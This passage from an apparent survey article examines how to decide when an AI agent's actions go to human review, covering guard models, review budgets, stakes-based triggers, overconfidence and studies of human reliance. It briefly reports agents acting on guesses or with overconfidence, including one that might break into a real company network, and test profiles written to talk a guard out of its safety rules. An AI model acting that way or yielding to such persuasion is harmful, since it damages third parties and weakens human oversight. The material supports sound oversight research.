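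An agent can also reach the correct result by guessing. *EgoUseBench* (2026) includes 28 website tasks in which the user's request could refer to more than one item. The researchers reviewed the successful runs to see what each agent knew when it chose an item. In 20 of 23 successes with the model Terra, and 18 of 21 with Gemini, at least two items were still plausible when the agent picked the right one. A designer who tunes a trigger on task success alone would count these runs as evidence that no question was needed.

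### A guard that can execute, ask or refuse

A designer can have a separate model inspect each action instead of relying on the agent to interrupt itself. Most such guards label actions safe or unsafe. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) argues that this label combines the question of whether an action is harmful in itself with the question of whether this user wants it. The paper's guard chooses between executing the action, asking the user and refusing. It asks when an action is acceptable in principle but its purpose or target is unclear, and it refuses when the action would be unacceptable whatever the user meant.

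To train the guard, the researchers ran agents on working copies of business software, including a code-hosting site, a team chat and a health-records system. They added cases from existing safety tests, for a total of 9,203 steps. Two language models labelled every step, and the researchers settled disagreements and checked the whole test set. Some tasks came with a short profile of the user. A cautious user wants to confirm anything irreversible, and a permissive one has approved routine work in advance, so the correct label for an action can depend on the user. A third type of profile is written to persuade the guard to ignore a safety rule.

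The guard gives a probability to each decision. If refusing is the most likely, it refuses. Otherwise it computes

q = P(execute) / [ P(execute) + P(ask) ]

and executes the action if q is at least a threshold τ. Suppose the guard gives 50% to executing, 30% to asking and 20% to refusing. Then q is 0.625, so it executes the action if τ is 0.5 and asks if τ is 0.7. A hospital could set τ high and a personal notebook could set it low, using the same trained guard. Changing τ never turns a refusal into an action.

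Models without this training tended to proceed when they should have asked a question. Those with 3 to 4 billion parameters failed to ask about more than 56% of the steps that needed a question. DeepSeek-V3 asked about only 3.7% of the steps it should have executed, but failed to ask about more than 57% of those that needed a question. The strongest general models chose correctly 70–73% of the time. Chen and colleagues report that their small guard was more accurate than all of them and had low rates of both missed and unnecessary questions.

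This is a learned rule, and it uses neither the epistemic-aleatoric distinction nor a measure of total uncertainty. It counts as correct when it matches what the annotators thought the guard should do. Whether asking improves the outcome depends instead on how the agent's expected loss compares with the human's, as in learning to defer.

### What 500 reviews can catch

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 100 of them are wrong, and its supervisors have time to review 500. If they choose at random, they will catch 5 errors on average. A trigger does better if it tends to give wrong actions higher scores than right ones. The table shows how much better, assuming that the scores of right and wrong actions follow two bell curves of equal width and that reviewers recognise every error they see.

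| How often a wrong action outscores a right one | Errors caught | Errors missed | Reviews that find nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (random) | 5 | 95 | 495 |
| 59% | 9 | 91 | 491 |
| 75% | 24 | 76 | 476 |
| 90% | 55 | 45 | 445 |

The 59% row matches how well stated confidence ranked steps in the article-search test. A trigger at that level would catch nearly twice as many errors as random review but still miss nine in ten. A trigger at 90% would catch eleven times as many as random review, which would be well worth having. Yet 89% of its reviews would find no error, because only 1 in 100 actions is wrong. Reviewers who see that many false alarms may start approving actions without reading them, a problem that Chen and colleagues link to older research on alarm fatigue.

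A trigger based on uncertainty misses the errors the agent is most confident about. Suppose an agent in a security exercise is 99% sure that the network it has found is part of a simulation. If it is wrong, breaking in will harm a real company, but the agent will still predict a very good outcome and its uncertainty score will stay low. Separating epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty wouldn't help if the sampled answers or ensemble members were all wrong in the same way.

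Overconfidence of this kind is common. Matsnev compared GPT-5.1's stated confidence with its results on five benchmarks under three prompts and found the confidence too high in all fifteen combinations. The average gap ranged from 24 to 66 percentage points.

Supervisors can use some of their reviews to check a random sample of the actions that the trigger passed. This helps them estimate how many errors get through, but it catches few of them. If 45 errors remain among 9,500 unreviewed actions, 100 random reviews will find about half an error on average. Repeating this over ten batches of work would find about five, enough for a rough estimate.

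### Triggers based on stakes

A trigger can also depend on how much damage an action could do. If a reviewer would catch any mistake, the value of asking is the chance that the action is wrong times the damage it would do. A review is worthwhile if that value is more than the review costs.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an agent has misformatted a draft, which would take 5 minutes to fix, and a 0.5% chance that it is about to delete the wrong database, which would take 10,000 minutes to rebuild. The expected losses are 1 minute and 50 minutes. A two-minute review is therefore worthwhile only for the deletion, but a trigger based on uncertainty alone would flag the draft instead, because that error is more likely.

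An overconfident agent would underestimate the expected loss, so requiring review of the most damaging actions is safer, whatever the agent believes. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes a related approach, *capability gating*, which grants or withholds whole classes of irreversible operations before the agent starts work. This approach is coarse, but it can limit the worst harm when confidence scores are inaccurate.

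With the same review budget, such a rule can prevent more damage even though it catches fewer errors. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 actions are irreversible and 2 of those are wrong. If an ordinary error does 1 unit of damage and an irreversible one does 100, the 100 errors would do 298 units in total without review. A trigger from the 75% row catches about 24 errors and prevents about 71 units, assuming it ranks irreversible errors no better than others. If supervisors instead review all 200 irreversible actions and use the trigger for the remaining 300 reviews, they catch only about 19 errors but prevent about 217 units.

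Agents seem to pay too little attention to stakes on their own. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five setups of widely used coding agents on 69 families of server-management tasks based on real incidents. The researchers varied how clear the user's intention was, how clearly the instruction identified its target, and how far the damage could spread, while keeping the safe action the same. An unclear target was the main reason agents acted on the wrong thing, while signs that a mistake would spread widely had only a weak effect. This is a reason to put the check on stakes outside the agent, so that it doesn't depend on the agent noticing the danger.

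Critics usually object that such rules interrupt too often. Chen and colleagues complain that a rule for a whole category of commands may treat writing to a scratch file the same as deleting every user's home directory. As a compromise, their user profiles could let a person approve routine operations in advance, while the guard still requests approval for unusual ones. The stakes also depend on facts outside the command, such as whether a backup exists, so someone has to keep that information up to date.

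### What people do with the two labels

Once an action reaches a human, the agent could report which kind of uncertainty it has. Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested whether this changes how much people rely on an AI's advice. In each of two experiments, 80 people estimated house prices, saw a price range from an AI, and could then revise their estimates. The researchers measured reliance as the fraction of the distance people moved from their first estimate to the middle of the range. Someone who first guessed $400,000, saw a range centred on $500,000 and settled on $450,000 would score 0.5.

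In the first experiment, half the participants learned that the width of the range reflected "data uncertainty" (aleatoric), and the other half that it reflected "knowledge uncertainty" (epistemic). All had passed a test on what their term meant. People relied less on the advice as the range widened, but the label made no significant difference. Reliance may have fallen faster under the epistemic label (p = 0.08).

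In the second experiment, one group saw only the overall range, while the other also saw a rating for each kind of uncertainty, from very low to very high. Average reliance was 0.48 without the ratings and 0.45 with them, not a significant difference. Among people who saw the ratings, reliance averaged 0.88 when both were very low and 0.18 when both were very high. The effects of the two kinds did not differ significantly at any level. In an exploratory analysis, however, people who saw the ratings rejected highly uncertain advice outright more often.

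There is a case for treating the two differently. If house prices vary for reasons nobody can foresee, the AI's estimate may still be the best available, so a wide range is no reason to prefer one's own guess. If the AI has seen few similar houses, a person who knows the area should trust their own judgement more. But in the first experiment, the researchers shifted the AI's estimates away from the true prices by an amount that depended only on the width of the range, so people lost nothing by ignoring the label.

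The experiments had about 40 people in each group, so they could have missed a modest difference. The participants were members of the public who had no special knowledge of the houses and could not look anything up or consult anyone. Holstein and colleagues therefore tested whether the labels change how much people trust advice, not whether the labels help a reviewer decide what to find out next.
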